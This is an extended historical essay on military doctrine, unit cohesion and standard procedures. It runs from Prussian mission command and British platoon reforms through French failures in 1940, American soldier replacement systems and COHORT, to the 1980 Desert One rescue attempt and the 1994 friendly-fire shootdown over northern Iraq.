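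Mission command needs officers who think about war in the same terms but are free to reach different solutions. German instructors taught a common vocabulary and a common view of war, but their exercises had no approved solution. In reviewing a student's plan, they asked what he had considered, and whether the plan followed from it and had a reasonable chance of success. Superiors and subordinates spent long hours over maps and sand tables until they knew how each other thought. Mission command let a colonel predict what his captains would try to achieve. This was less precise than predicting what his men would do, as drill had allowed, but the prediction still held when circumstances changed.

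Many officers considered this dangerous. Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski led the opposition. According to *Infantry Doctrine-4*, from the same history as *Infantry Doctrine-2*, they argued that soldiers overcome fear only under close supervision, so an attack needs dense firing lines that officers can control. They also argued that a man who has dug in may not get up again, and that delegation would undermine commanding officers' authority. According to *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, opponents of delegation wanted detailed orders precisely because enemy fire scattered the troops and junior leaders were becoming too independent.

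Ardant du Picq would have recognized this argument's account of soldiers hiding, and Spicheren was a fair example of the problems independence could cause. But on 18 August 1870, at St. Privat near Metz, the Prussian Guard had attacked over open ground in the dense formations that Scherff and Boguslawski wanted to preserve, and lost about 8,000 men. General Sigismund von Schlichting, who wrote the part of the 1888 regulations on combat, replied in effect that officers had already lost control because of modern rifles, and could only decide whether to prepare their subordinates for it.

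The regulations were a compromise that let the traditionalists keep their company and battalion columns on the drill ground. In the foreword the Kaiser threatened serious reprimands for anyone who departed from the parts on formal drill and parades. Officers who misunderstood the part on combat would only be corrected in training, which was how Prussia tried to make their judgement uniform. The training took effect slowly. At the manoeuvres of the 1890s infantry often attacked in masses again, and when a commission met in 1906 to write a new manual, its members were still arguing. General von Bülow, for one, accepted dispersed formations but not delegated tactics (*Infantry Doctrine-5*).

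In 1914 Bülow commanded the Second Army in the invasion of France, beside Alexander von Kluck's First Army. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* judges that mission command served the Germans very well at the lower levels, where acting at once was usually better than waiting for news. It makes the same claim for the highest level, but the communications it describes give reason to doubt this. Messages to supreme headquarters could take 24 hours, and the radio link between Kluck and Bülow was unreliable. In early September each army reacted to the enemy in front of it, and the two moved apart, opening a gap near the Marne that British and French troops entered. Both generals had come up through the same army, but neither could know from that where the other was.

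### The British platoon, 1916 and 1917

The German army had taken decades to train its officers in a common doctrine, and the British tried to produce something similar in the middle of a war. When they attacked on the Somme in July 1916, many of their divisions consisted of men who had volunteered since August 1914, led by officers with little more experience. General headquarters and the armies under it issued guidance, but they left much of the training to individual divisions, which taught different things.

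In *The Somme* (2005), Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson checked how the battalions in the first attack on 1 July had crossed no man's land. Of 80 battalions, 53 had crept forward before the start and ten rushed from their own trench. Only twelve walked steadily forward in lines, though legend has it that nearly all did. The British lost over 57,000 men that day. Prior and Wilson do not blame these losses mainly on uneven training, because even well-chosen formations failed where the artillery had left German machine guns in action. The 18th Division, whose commander, Ivor Maxse, was known for careful training, took its objectives, but it attacked in the south, where the British artillery had been much more effective.

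In February 1917 the General Staff issued a pamphlet known as SS 143, which the American War Department reprinted that June as *Instructions for the Training of Platoons for Offensive Action* (1917). SS 143 gave every platoon in the army the same organization, with a small headquarters and four sections of about nine men. One section threw hand grenades, one fired rifle grenades, one operated a Lewis light machine gun, and one consisted of picked riflemen and scouts. A platoon needed at least 28 men besides its officer and could have up to 44.

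The Long, Long Trail's *Infantry platoons in offensive action* explains how this changed the way a platoon attacked. Before 1917 the platoon was essentially a body of riflemen. At a strongpoint it tended to stop, take cover and wait for the units on either side, while the enemy kept shooting at it. Under the new scheme, the rifle grenades and the Lewis gun pinned the defenders down while the riflemen and bombers kept moving and attacked from the flank. A second lieutenant could start this without asking anyone, and his four section commanders already knew their parts.

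Each new platoon had the same four sections. Frederick's battalions had numbered identical platoons so that they would fire at different moments, while the British divided the work within each platoon by giving its sections different weapons and roles. So that casualties could be replaced, every man learned to use the rifle and the grenade, and the riflemen also had to master either the Lewis gun or the rifle grenade.

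The General Staff said it had laid down a "normal formation" for the attack because there was little time for training and junior commanders lacked experience. Parrott similarly thought the elaborate Dutch drill books were most useful to a state without veterans. But the staff conceded in the pamphlet that nobody could prescribe the correct action for every situation. Section and platoon commanders were to act "on their own initiative, without waiting for orders", because even a company commander could no longer control the fight. The staff also seems to have shared Ardant du Picq's view of small groups. When the army needed men to dig or carry, it was to take complete sections under their own leaders, never a certain number of men from the platoon.

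The staff built partly on others' work. While Arthur Solly-Flood was working on what became SS 143, others were trying their own schemes. *BEF Battalion Reorganization 1916/17* (MikeMeech, 2020), a post on a forum for historians of the war, points to a Fourth Army document of December 1916 in the Guards Division's war diary. The British thus accidentally had something like the separate drafts Clausewitz had recommended, and then imposed one version on everyone.

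Paddy Griffith, in *Battle Tactics of the Western Front* (1994), treats SS 143 as the point at which the British replaced lines of riflemen with flexible groups built around several weapons. British attacks became more effective in 1917, but it is hard to tell how much the pamphlet contributed, because the artillery was improving at the same time, with more heavy guns, better fuses and a better-timed barrage in front of the infantry. Most clearly, the pamphlet gave half-trained officers a sound plan to start from.

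### The methodical battle and Sedan

France came out of the First World War with a different doctrine, called the *bataille conduite* or methodical battle. The French believed that firepower gave the defender an immense advantage, so an attacker had to assemble huge quantities of guns and shells and use them in careful order. The infantry advanced a kilometre or two behind a barrage to a preset line, then halted while the artillery prepared the next step. Small Wars Journal describes units moving obediently between such lines on strict timetables. Senior commanders made the decisions. The historian Julian Jackson, quoted in Air Force Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018), writes that the army wanted above all to avoid improvised "encounter" battles. In such battles, of which Spicheren was one, moving armies run into each other unprepared.

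The doctrine was slow, but it suited the army that had to use it. France had a much smaller population than Germany, could not bear losses like those of 1914 to 1918 again, and relied on conscripts who for some years served only twelve months. Eugenia Kiesling, in *Arming Against Hitler* (1996), emphasizes that most of the wartime army would be poorly trained reservists. She argues that French officers adapted their doctrine to what such men could do and then persuaded themselves that it was also the best way to fight. Robert Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985) gives more weight to the memory of 1918, when centrally controlled artillery had worked.

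It was also consistent, and it succeeded in a central respect, since it let reservists, guns and tanks work together on a plan everyone understood. But a commander who makes the decisions himself needs to hear quickly what is happening. The French army spent only 0.15% of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939, because field telephones were enough for a slow battle.

In May 1940 the main German attack came through the Ardennes to the river Meuse. Troops under Erwin Rommel first crossed at Houx, in Belgium, before midnight on 12 May. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, the French corps commander there did not learn of the crossing until seven the next morning, and the army commander, General Corap, did not understand how serious it was until that evening. At Sedan, where Heinz Guderian's corps crossed on the afternoon of 13 May, the local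 divisional commander's command post was about eight kilometres behind the town and the army commander's was about 45. German commanders were usually close to the fighting.

Doughty describes the result in *The Breaking Point* (1990). On the evening of 13 May, the French corps at Sedan ordered its reserve infantry and tank battalions forward. Crowded roads, panic among the troops in front and a divisional commander who waited for clearer orders delayed the counterattack until about half past seven the next morning. By then German tanks were crossing the river. A counterattack during the night would have met mainly infantry.

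Guderian then pushed west out of his bridgehead on his own initiative. The historian Roth, quoted in the Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940*, thinks this gave the German attack a momentum that nobody had calculated. *Victory in the West 1940* replies that such decisions are the essence of mission command, and that planners by definition cannot calculate them. The Germans had worked between the wars to prepare commanders for such decisions. *German War Gaming* (Vego 2012) reports that they greatly increased the number and variety of their war games, which became one of the main ways of educating future commanders. But Guderian, like Kameke, gambled against an enemy who reacted slowly, and historians would judge him more harshly if French reserves had cut him off.

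*Trying Not to Lose It* notes that military explanations of the French collapse have mostly concentrated on doctrine and tactics. The historian Don Alexander, quoted in Intersec (2024), offers a strong rival explanation, attributing the German victory on the Meuse to "an erroneous strategy" rather than to outdated French tactics. The French high command had sent its best mobile forces, including its main reserve, the Seventh Army, into Belgium and the Netherlands. That left weak divisions of older reservists, with little behind them, to face seven German armoured divisions on the Meuse.

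The battle of Gembloux, in central Belgium, supports Alexander. On 14 and 15 May, French infantry and artillery stopped two German armoured divisions there, and withdrew only because the front on the Meuse had broken. Jeffery Gunsburg calls this a "legitimate test" of whether the French army's tactics could withstand the German ones. The methodical battle worked when good troops had guns in place and the enemy attacked from the front. History of War's review of Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster* concludes that a clear and well-understood doctrine has no value if it is wrong. That seems too harsh after Gembloux, because the French doctrine suited one kind of battle even though it failed badly in another.

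Deployment is also difficult to separate from doctrine. Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, counts about 2,400 tanks on each side in May 1940. The Germans concentrated theirs in ten armoured divisions. The French did not, which Doughty attributes to a failure to see what mechanized forces could do, so doctrine was behind this deployment decision. The lack of a large reserve was probably the main reason the breakthrough led to the fall of France. The breakthrough itself owed more to doctrine, since the reserves at Sedan arrived too late.

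### Biddle's modern system

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) offers a general theory of such cases. He found that the usual measures of material strength, such as population or the size of an army, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. Results depended much more on what he calls force employment, or how an army uses its men and weapons. By 1918, in his account, the major armies had worked out a "modern system" for surviving modern firepower. Attackers spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while other weapons fire on the enemy to keep him from shooting back. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold back reserves. An army that fights this way loses far fewer men to the same weapons than one that does not.

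Biddle tested the theory on three operations that rival theories should struggle to explain. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British front with much the same technology that had produced years of deadlock. British platoons had been training from SS 143 for a year, but their commanders had put too many of them near the front line and kept too few in reserve. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with a great superiority in tanks and aircraft, and a deep German defence stopped them. In computer simulations of a tank battle from the third case, the Gulf War of 1991, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis had properly prepared positions. Biddle also used databases of wars and battles, but these did not record how armies had employed their forces, so his statistical tests of that factor are indirect.

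Biddle's findings support good doctrine but give no reason to value uniform doctrine for its own sake. The French of 1940 had a more uniform method than the Germans who beat them, and the Austrians of 1866 uniformly charged with the bayonet. If a method exposes men to fire, teaching it to every battalion spreads the losses across the army, as Prussia found with the oblique order in 1806. Biddle did not compare armies that used the same good method more or less consistently, so he cannot say how much consistency adds.

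His theory still supports uniformity for a practical reason. The modern system is hard to learn, and it depends on thousands of junior leaders making sensible decisions out of sight of their superiors. If only a few battalions can do it, the battalions beside them stop at the first strongpoint and leave the advancing battalions' flanks open. An army therefore needs a common standard of training, but it has to train its lieutenants to choose different actions when the ground and the enemy differ.

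## Soldiers as replacement parts, 1942 to the present

Ardant du Picq had advised keeping men who knew each other together. In the Second World War the U.S. Army did nearly the opposite, filling gaps in its fighting divisions with individual soldiers whom nobody there had met. It had previously replaced whole divisions with other divisions, but according to Time's wartime article *Army Navy Spare Parts*, new men now served "solely to keep the original divisions going".

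### From the training centre to the rifle company

The Army worked this way because it had only 89 divisions. With so few, and with nearly a third of the Army sent to the Pacific, commanders in France and Germany had to keep their divisions in action more or less continuously, as Mansoor (2006) explains in his talk *The GI Offensive in Europe*. The Army trained about 2.67 million enlisted men as replacements, more than twice as many as were serving in all 89 divisions at the end of the war.

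A recruit trained in a standard specialty, such as rifleman, and could in principle fill any vacancy for that specialty in any division. He then travelled through a series of replacement depots, which soldiers called "repple depples", in open trucks and railway freight cars, with long waits between moves. Towell (2004) writes in *Forging the Sword*, a study of how the Army has manned its units, that the journey could take four or five months, during which the men lost fitness, skill and confidence. The historian Robert Rush thinks such long journeys were more typical of supporting troops than of infantrymen. An Army board that reviewed the system in 1947 called the men in it "a mass of bewildered individuals".

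Before men went overseas, the Army also broke up groups that had trained together. Between March and September 1944, four divisions totaling 52,000 men lost more than 27,000 to transfers and took in more than 39,000. Losses in Europe then changed the divisions' makeup again.

| Unit | Period | Casualties | Share of full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th Infantry Division | 1944–45 | 35,545 | 252% |
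| 9th Infantry Division | June 1944–May 1945 | over 33,000 | nearly 250% |
| 28th Infantry Division | September–December 1944 | almost 20,000 | about 130% |
| 22nd Infantry Regiment, part of the 4th Division | 18 days from 16 November 1944 | over 2,800 | about 86% |

The figures for the 4th Division come from Towell and those for the 9th from Mansoor. The total for the 28th comes from Holt's *Operational Performance of the U.S. 28th Infantry Division, September to December 1944* (1994), and the 22nd Infantry's comes from Perlego's summary of Rush's history of the regiment, *Hell in Hürtgen Forest*. Divisions lost men to sickness and accidents as well as enemy fire, and a wounded man who returned and was wounded again counts twice. The 4th Division had the worst losses, but 18 of the 42 infantry divisions that fought in Europe lost more men than they had at any one time.

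Rifle companies turned over much faster than whole divisions. Holt finds that infantrymen made up less than 40% of the 28th Division but suffered 80 to 90% of its casualties. If the 4th Division's losses followed the same pattern, its infantry lost about five times its own number. Even in Italy in 1943, only 34% of the infantrymen in line companies had come overseas with their units, according to the historian John McManus, quoted by Defense Media Network.

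### What a new man did not know

Mansoor says that soldiers who entered combat without enough training and teamwork suffered an inordinate share of the casualties, but he gives no numbers. Casualty counts alone would not show whether he is right. If two-thirds of a company are replacements, they will make up about two-thirds of its casualties even if a newcomer is no more likely to be hit than a veteran. A fair comparison would need to adjust for the number of days each group spent under fire. It would also need to account for veterans having already survived, perhaps because they were more careful to begin with.

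There is better evidence about why a newcomer might have been in more danger. The history website EUCMH (2021), drawing on Rush, describes how the few remaining veterans often avoided new men, whose mistakes could get others killed, so they did not pass on what they had learned to the people who most needed it. The terrain also mattered. Adams, in *Review of Hell in Hürtgen Forest*, notes that in this dense forest near the German-Belgian border, whole units went the wrong way and soldiers got lost between the rear and their own front line.

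A replacement might therefore have the same training as the man whose place he took and still be less useful. Part of a company's ability came from its members' knowledge of one another and of the place where they were fighting, which the Army could not teach at a training centre in the United States. Replacements formed around the surviving veterans, whatever their rank. The 22nd Infantry's rifle companies each lost nearly 140% of their strength in the forest, yet the regiment kept fighting.

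In November 1944, two of the three battalions in the 28th Division's 112th Infantry Regiment fled the same forest in panic. The division lost 248 officers and 5,452 enlisted men between 2 and 19 November, and the Pennsylvania National Guard writes that some units lost their entire chain of command. A month later, after time in a quieter sector, the regiment won a Presidential Unit Citation for its defence in the Battle of the Bulge. It received replacements through the same system before both battles, so the system alone cannot explain the panic.

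Many divisions set up their own schools to prepare new men before they joined a company. The 83rd Division's course lasted two and a half days, while the 104th's lasted twelve and included practice in shooting, squad tactics and moving at night, with plenty of time to ask the instructors about combat. Towell also cites wartime surveys by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, in which 65% of replacements said they had felt they belonged in their new unit within a week. This is encouraging, but the surveys could not include men who died in their first week, and a man can feel welcome in a squad well before he knows how it works.

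### The German comparison

In *Fighting Power* (1982), the best-known attack on the American system, Martin van Creveld argued that the system was responsible, perhaps more than any other single factor, for the U.S. Army's weaknesses. He admired the German method, under which each division drew its recruits from a particular battalion in its home district. The division's own officers brought them to the front in groups and trained them further, if possible while the division was out of the line, so a recruit knew some of his comrades before he fought.

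Van Creveld and others who held this view could point to calculations by Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel. Dupuy fitted a mathematical model to 81 engagements of 1943 and 1944 and concluded that the Germans produced about 20% more fighting power per man than the Americans and British they faced. The historian John Sloan Brown objected that Dupuy's equations gave too much weight to American aircraft and artillery and too little to the advantages of defence. The Germans were defending in 65 of the 78 battles he discussed.

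Dupuy's results are also awkward for the argument about replacements. The Allied division he rated highest, at nearly half again the average, was the American 88th, which served in Italy. It had avoided most of the transfers that disrupted other divisions during their training, which supports van Creveld's belief in stability. But once overseas it made up its losses with individual replacements like everyone else. (Brown's grandfather had commanded the division, so Brown had a personal interest in its reputation, but Dupuy did not.)

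In 1948, Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz argued from interrogations of German prisoners that a soldier kept fighting as long as he felt he belonged to his primary group, the handful of men in his squad or platoon who gave him affection and expected something of him. Some deserters told their interrogators that they had first asked their comrades for permission. In a passage quoted in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016), Shils and Janowitz wrote that Nazi convictions had sustained the German army "only to a very slight extent".

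Omer Bartov, a historian of the German army, doubted that prisoners would admit to Nazi beliefs when their captors asked. He also pointed out that most of these groups did not last on the Eastern Front. By November 1941, five months after the invasion of the Soviet Union, the infantry there had lost half its men. The army put most of its new men into new divisions, and the replacements who reached the old ones were too few and too mixed to form new primary groups. Many of these units still fought on for years, which Bartov attributes largely to ideology and hatred of the enemy. The army also executed about 15,000 soldiers on that front for offences such as indiscipline and defeatism.

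If units fought on after their primary groups had gone, they did not need those groups to endure, but they may still have fought badly. Bartov himself says that the shrunken divisions received tasks far beyond their abilities because they still had the names of full divisions. Rush found something similar in the Hürtgen Forest, where the Germans merged exhausted units with new arrivals under officers who, in Adams's summary, knew neither the men nor the ground. The Americans kept their regiments in place and sent them replacements, so at least the headquarters and a few veterans in each company remained. Rush had served in the 22nd Infantry, though he based his account on daily strength reports and interviews from both sides.

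Mansoor concedes that the Army ran its replacement system poorly, but he thinks it was the right system for an army with so few divisions. Without individual replacements, units would have stayed in the line and shrunk, as German ones often did. He was a serving American colonel, but he is convincing on this point. Van Creveld compares the German method as designed with the American method under heavy casualties, and by 1944 the Germans could seldom use theirs.

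American commanders had some alternatives. In Italy, General Mark Clark managed to rotate divisions out of the line so they could rest and absorb new men. Planners considered giving each division a fourth regiment for the same purpose, but rejected the idea because they expected generals to send all four into battle. In 1945 the Army agreed to send replacements overseas in groups of four who would stay together, but the war ended before anyone could judge the results.

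### One-year tours in Korea and Vietnam

After 1945 the Army had a new reason to move soldiers one at a time. Studies of psychiatric casualties suggested that men in Normandy began to show emotional exhaustion after 40 to 45 consecutive days of combat, and that infantrymen in North Africa tended to break down after a total of 200 to 240 days. The Army decided to limit each man's exposure to combat. In Korea it sent soldiers home after tours whose length changed during the war and for a time depended on how close they were to the front. In Vietnam nearly every Army soldier left exactly a year after arriving.

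Clark, who took command in Korea in 1952, wanted to rotate whole units instead, but the Army's personnel managers found that building the extra units would require too many men. General Matthew Ridgway had opposed the idea because inexperienced troops would lose the chance to fight beside soldiers who already knew the enemy, the climate and the terrain. Rotating a whole unit preserves what its members know about one another, but it also removes their knowledge of the place all at once.

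The fixed tour also removed experienced men on a schedule. According to several accounts cited by Towell, a soldier in Vietnam needed about two months to learn his job and became very cautious in his last two. With a 12-month tour, a third of a unit is always in one of those periods if arrivals are spread evenly and nobody is killed or wounded. With an 18-month tour the share would fall to 22%, which may be one reason a 1970 Army staff study judged that the longer tour would have been more efficient.

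The one-year limit on tours seems to have reduced psychiatric breakdown among individual soldiers, as intended. In 1968 psychiatric cases made up 6% of medical evacuations from Vietnam, compared with about 23% from combat theatres in the Second World War. However, fighting in Vietnam was more intermittent, and soldiers got more rest and hot food, so the limit cannot explain the whole difference.

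The drug use, refusals to fight and attacks on officers that many critics blamed on this constant turnover spread through the Army only late in the war, years after the turnover began. Kaplan (1987), an Army officer and historian, writes that the units of 1965 were far better prepared than those that began the wars in Korea and Europe. Most of the soldiers in those 1965 units began leaving in the summer of 1966, and by then turnover was already diluting experience. But the sociologist Charles Moskos, who interviewed soldiers in Vietnam, dated the general breakdown of discipline to 1970–72, when the United States was withdrawing and few men wanted to be the last to die. Turnover may have left units less cohesive once they lost their purpose, but it had not broken them before that.

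The case against short tours is stronger for officers. Most held a combat command for no more than six months, and many later said they had become competent only in the last month or two. Studies from 1965 and 1966 found that in sizable firefights, battalions whose commanders had been in the job longer suffered casualties at two-thirds the rate of the others. This is some of the best numerical evidence that time in a post matters, but the Army may have let its better commanders stay longer.

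### The COHORT experiment

In the summer of 1980 General Edward Meyer, the Army's chief of staff, had about 3,000 recruits form platoons that stayed together through training and into their first units. This grew into COHORT (Cohesion, Operational Readiness, and Training). In its basic form, enough recruits for a company trained together, joined a group of officers and sergeants, and served together until the company disbanded after three years. Each company began with extra men so that it could lose some without bringing in replacements. In practice only the junior soldiers stayed together, because officers kept rotating and sergeants stayed only somewhat longer than usual.

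The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research studied the results. *New Manning System Field Evaluation* (Marlowe, 1985) set out a three-year evaluation with repeated surveys. By early 1989 the institute's researchers had gathered 37,000 survey interviews and observed 94 COHORT and 60 ordinary battalions and companies. *Unit Manning System* (Vaitkus, 1994) makes the clearest comparison. It reanalyses the first companies sent to Europe in 1983, matching nine of them with ordinary companies from the same battalions, so each pair had the same post, type of unit and battalion commander. About 400 junior soldiers from the COHORT companies and 285 from the ordinary ones answered the questions.

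| Junior soldiers who agreed that | COHORT | Ordinary companies |
|---|---|---|
| people in the company feel very close | 55% | 25% |
| they know the people they work with very well | 70% | 49% |
| people in the company look out for each other | 40% | 22% |
| the company's level of training is very high | 53% | 39% |
| they would want their workmates with them in a war | 53% | 43% |

Men in COHORT companies did not like their squad mates any better than men in non-COHORT companies did. In both groups, 72% said their squad mates were "okay". The COHORT men were less likely to say without qualification that they would lend a squad mate money in an emergency (64% against 78%), because more of them answered that it depended. Vaitkus warns against reading this as a lack of concern. After two years of living together, the men may have known which squad mates repaid their debts.

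COHORT soldiers had no more confidence than the others in their officers, their weapons or their own skills. Vaitkus argues from this that they were not giving favourable answers because the Army had told them they were special, or they would have praised everything. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the programme had "cohesion" in its name and soldiers could guess which answer researchers hoped for. But in later rounds junior soldiers in COHORT companies again reported closer ties, although these weakened somewhat over the three years. They were prouder of their company and more willing to go to war with it only where they rated their leaders, weapons and training, on the whole, at least as highly as soldiers in ordinary companies rated theirs.

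This evidence comes from what soldiers said. Nobody established whether COHORT companies fought better, or even whether they trained to a higher standard. The Army's training tests mostly scored individual skills, or scored group exercises in ways that made comparison impossible. In the mid-1980s a panel overseeing the programme had advised researchers not to bother measuring whether more cohesive units were more resilient in battle. The remaining evidence is mainly commanders' opinions. One told the researchers that his COHORT company kept untidy barracks and was too friendly, but was always the first to move out in an alert. Its privates loaded the vehicles before their sergeants arrived from home, while his other companies waited for orders.

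In 1985 the Army began to organize the whole 7th Infantry Division in California into COHORT units. Its commanders reported that these units overtook ordinary ones within 60 to 90 days and kept improving, because they never had to stop to teach beginners. But soldiers who had mastered an exercise wanted a harder one, and some sergeants had nothing more to teach them. Men who knew each other well also quickly came to share a low opinion of a bad leader. Commanders of the COHORT battalions and companies had to remove about a third of their most senior sergeants. The Army had already known that some of these sergeants were alcoholic or physically unfit.

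In its second year the division had to stay ready for rapid deployment, test a new type of organization and perform for many important visitors. Training suffered, and many leaders went back to giving orders the old way. By 1987 the institute's researchers judged that the division had met its conventional targets but failed in "the human dimensions". The division still performed well in the 1989 invasion of Panama, as did ordinary battalions, and Army researchers praised both for adapting to work they had not trained for.

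COHORT never covered more than about a tenth of the Army. To staff each new company, personnel officers took experienced sergeants and officers out of several others. "We appeared to be destroying cohesion in order to create it," said General Robert Elton, who had been in charge of Army personnel. From 1987 most COHORT units kept their soldiers together for no more than a year, and the Army suspended the programme in 1995.

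The Army tried again in 2003, with a plan to keep whole brigades together for three years at a time. It considered testing the plan first, but dropped the test to meet its timetable. Towell estimates that if every combat brigade followed the plan, 20 to 35% of them would be nearly unusable at any given time, because they had just disbanded and were training new soldiers. Few brigades are ever in that state under individual replacement. Unless the Army let stable brigades shrink, as the Germans had, it would also have to start sending them replacements they didn't know after their first battle.

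## Standard procedures between units: two failures, 1980 and 1994

The men of a COHORT company learned what to expect of one another by living together. But a soldier also depends on many people in other units whom he may never meet. Drill is little help with them, because it coordinates men who can see each other or hear the same officer. A standard operating procedure lets strangers rely on each other at a distance. If every pilot changes to the same radio frequency when he crosses a certain line, a controller far away can warn any of them without knowing who they are. This works only if everyone has the same instructions and follows them. In Iran in 1980, American units from different services had few common instructions. Over Iraq in 1994, they had two volumes of common instructions, but American fighters still shot down American helicopters.

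### Eight helicopters to Desert One

After Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the American military spent more than five months preparing to rescue the hostages. The plan was for helicopters from an aircraft carrier to meet transport planes at a site called Desert One, refuel, and carry the rescue troops on towards Tehran.

On the evening of 24 April 1980, eight RH-53D helicopters left the carrier *Nimitz* for Desert One, nearly 600 nautical miles away. They flew low and in radio silence. About two hours out, instruments in Helicopter 6 warned of a possible failure in a rotor blade. Its crew landed and abandoned it, and another helicopter picked them up. An hour later the others flew into a cloud of suspended dust and lost sight of one another. Some of Helicopter 5's flight instruments failed in a second, denser cloud, and its pilot turned back. Six helicopters reached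 Desert One, between 50 and 85 minutes late, and one of them had a broken hydraulic pump that nobody could repair in time.

The plan required six working helicopters and there were now five, so the task force commander called off the mission with the president's agreement. As the force prepared to leave, one helicopter moved aside to let another refuel and hit a C-130 transport plane. Eight men died. The rest flew out in the remaining planes, leaving five helicopters behind.

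Six senior officers under retired Admiral James Holloway reviewed the operation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) names helicopter failures and poor visibility as the direct causes of the failure. The officers attributed most of the other problems to improvised organization and excessive secrecy.

### Standardization, machines and secrecy

The Joint Chiefs had a contingency plan for such emergencies, but they did not build on it and had to create a joint task force from nothing. They chose a minesweeping squadron because it flew the right helicopter, and paired its Navy pilots with Marines who knew assault flying. Nine pilots had to be replaced in December. The senior Marine believed he was in charge of preparing the helicopter force. The task force commander may have thought otherwise, since he directed much of the force's training through a general whom others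 took to be a consultant on Iran.

The helicopter and C-130 crews did not always brief together before joint exercises or discuss them together afterwards. Some C-130 crews flew straight home and sent in their comments. Nobody rehearsed the whole rendezvous planned for Desert One. A trial ten days earlier had used two C-130s and four helicopters, but on the night of the mission there were more of both, with their engines running in the dark. The commander on the spot had no recognizable command post. Some pilots did not know who he was, and when someone told them to leave their helicopters and board the planes, they had to ask what authority that person had.

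Armbands and a full rehearsal would have dealt with much of this. But the reviewers judged that better control at Desert One would not have changed the outcome, because too few working helicopters had arrived.

Procedure contributed to the loss of Helicopter 6, though it looks like a purely mechanical failure. The warning meant a blade might have lost its pressurized nitrogen, either through a crack or something harmless like a leaky valve. The Navy's repair facility had examined 43 RH-53D blades after such warnings and found no cracks. The manufacturer had calculated in 1974 that even a cracked blade would last about 27 hours at 120 knots. The Air Force therefore let its helicopters of the same family fly for up to five hours after a warning, at up to 130 knots.

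The crew of Helicopter 6 followed their normal procedure and abandoned the aircraft about three hours' flight from Desert One. Under the Air Force's rule they could probably have reached the site, but perhaps not flown beyond it. A similar warning had already ended a training flight. The reviewers thought that an established squadron, with its own training and standardization staff, might have investigated that earlier warning.

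Secrecy did more to cause the loss of Helicopter 5. The plan's weather annex listed how often suspended dust occurred in each area and month, but the pilots had never heard of the problem. To keep the mission secret, the planners had separated the forecasters from the pilots and sent weather information through an intelligence officer. When the pilot turned back, he did not know, as the crew of the leading C-130 did, that the dust ended about 50 nautical miles ahead and that the sky over Desert One was clear. He later said that he would probably have gone on if he had known, and his helicopter would have been the sixth.

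The helicopter crews did have a common procedure for radio silence, under which hearing nothing meant that all was well and they should continue. It worked until the dust separated them. The leader turned out of the cloud, landed and called the task force commander on a special radio that the other crews could not hear. Everyone was following the same rule, but silence no longer meant that all was well, and the leader could not tell whether the others had gone on or turned back.

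More helicopters would have protected the mission against breakdowns, even if coordination had not improved. The reviewers found that the *Nimitz* could have launched eleven instead of eight. If each helicopter independently had a three-in-eight chance of dropping out, the rate on the actual mission, at least six would remain about 37% of the time with eight helicopters and about 81% of the time with eleven. The planners chose eight partly to reduce the risk of discovery, and the mission stayed secret until the force had left Iran.

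Holloway's group found "not a shred of evidence of culpable neglect or incompetence". William Odom, an officer on the National Security Council staff, was much harsher after reading the complete classified report. He told the president's national security adviser that the evidence, if accurate, led to "devastating conclusions" about the Joint Chiefs' ability to plan such operations (*Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*). On 23 August the public saw a version without the technical material, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

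The two judgements are compatible, since capable people can work within a poor organization. But Holloway's group also concluded that its proposed changes, even all together, could not have guaranteed success. Although the force clearly lost time and information because its organization was improvised, nobody can say whether a permanent one would have freed the hostages.

The failure helped lead to a 1986 law that reorganized the American military and to the creation of a permanent Special Operations Command in 1987.

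### The shootdown over northern Iraq

The multinational task force that patrolled northern Iraq in 1994 had much of what the rescue force had lacked. Since 1991 it had kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone there to protect the Kurds. All its aircrews had to read its Airspace Control Order, which set the rules for flying in the zone, and a daily schedule gave them their flying times and identification codes. Controllers followed the flights from an AWACS, a large radar plane, over Turkey. In more than 1,000 days the crews had flown over 50,000 hours without a major accident.

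On 14 April 1994 two Army Black Hawk helicopters were taking American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives to Irbil. Two Air Force F-15s searching the zone for hostile aircraft mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* ranks this as the deadliest friendly fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War.

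GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's investigators, traces how the electronic checks failed. A fighter can query an unknown aircraft by radio, and a friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code. The task force used one general code outside the zone and another inside it. The Black Hawk pilots were still using the outside code inside the zone, as they routinely did, and nobody had told them it was wrong. The head of the Air Force's accident board said this was why the F-15s got no answer. But a later Air Force analysis found that, at some of the settings the lead pilot described, his equipment should have displayed a reply whatever the code. The pilot also tried a separate, secure code and got a friendly answer for about a second, then nothing, and nobody has established why.

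The helicopters were also on a different radio frequency, so their pilots could not hear the F-15 pilots discussing them. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, point out that changing frequency would not have been enough, because the F-15s had anti-jamming radios and the Black Hawks did not. The Airspace Control Order required F-15 pilots to switch to an ordinary mode for several other types of aircraft without such radios, but its list omitted the Black Hawk.

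The AWACS crew could still have warned the F-15s. It knew that the helicopters had taken off again from Zakhu, a town near the border, and its equipment picked up friendly signals from them for several minutes before the shootdown. But the controller tracking them thought they were still near the edge of the zone. The helicopter pilots had given their destination as "LIMA", a code name, and he did not look up which city it meant. When mountains blocked the helicopters' signals, their symbol disappeared from the screens. The lead F-15 pilot reported an unknown contact, and the AWACS crew replied that it had nothing there. When he reported it again, the crew confirmed a radar return but did not mention that it might be friendly.

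The crew was on its first day working together. It had trained in one simulator session instead of the required two. Some members missed that session, and its list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks. Two experienced instructors were aboard to explain local practice, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was in the rest area, where he read and napped.

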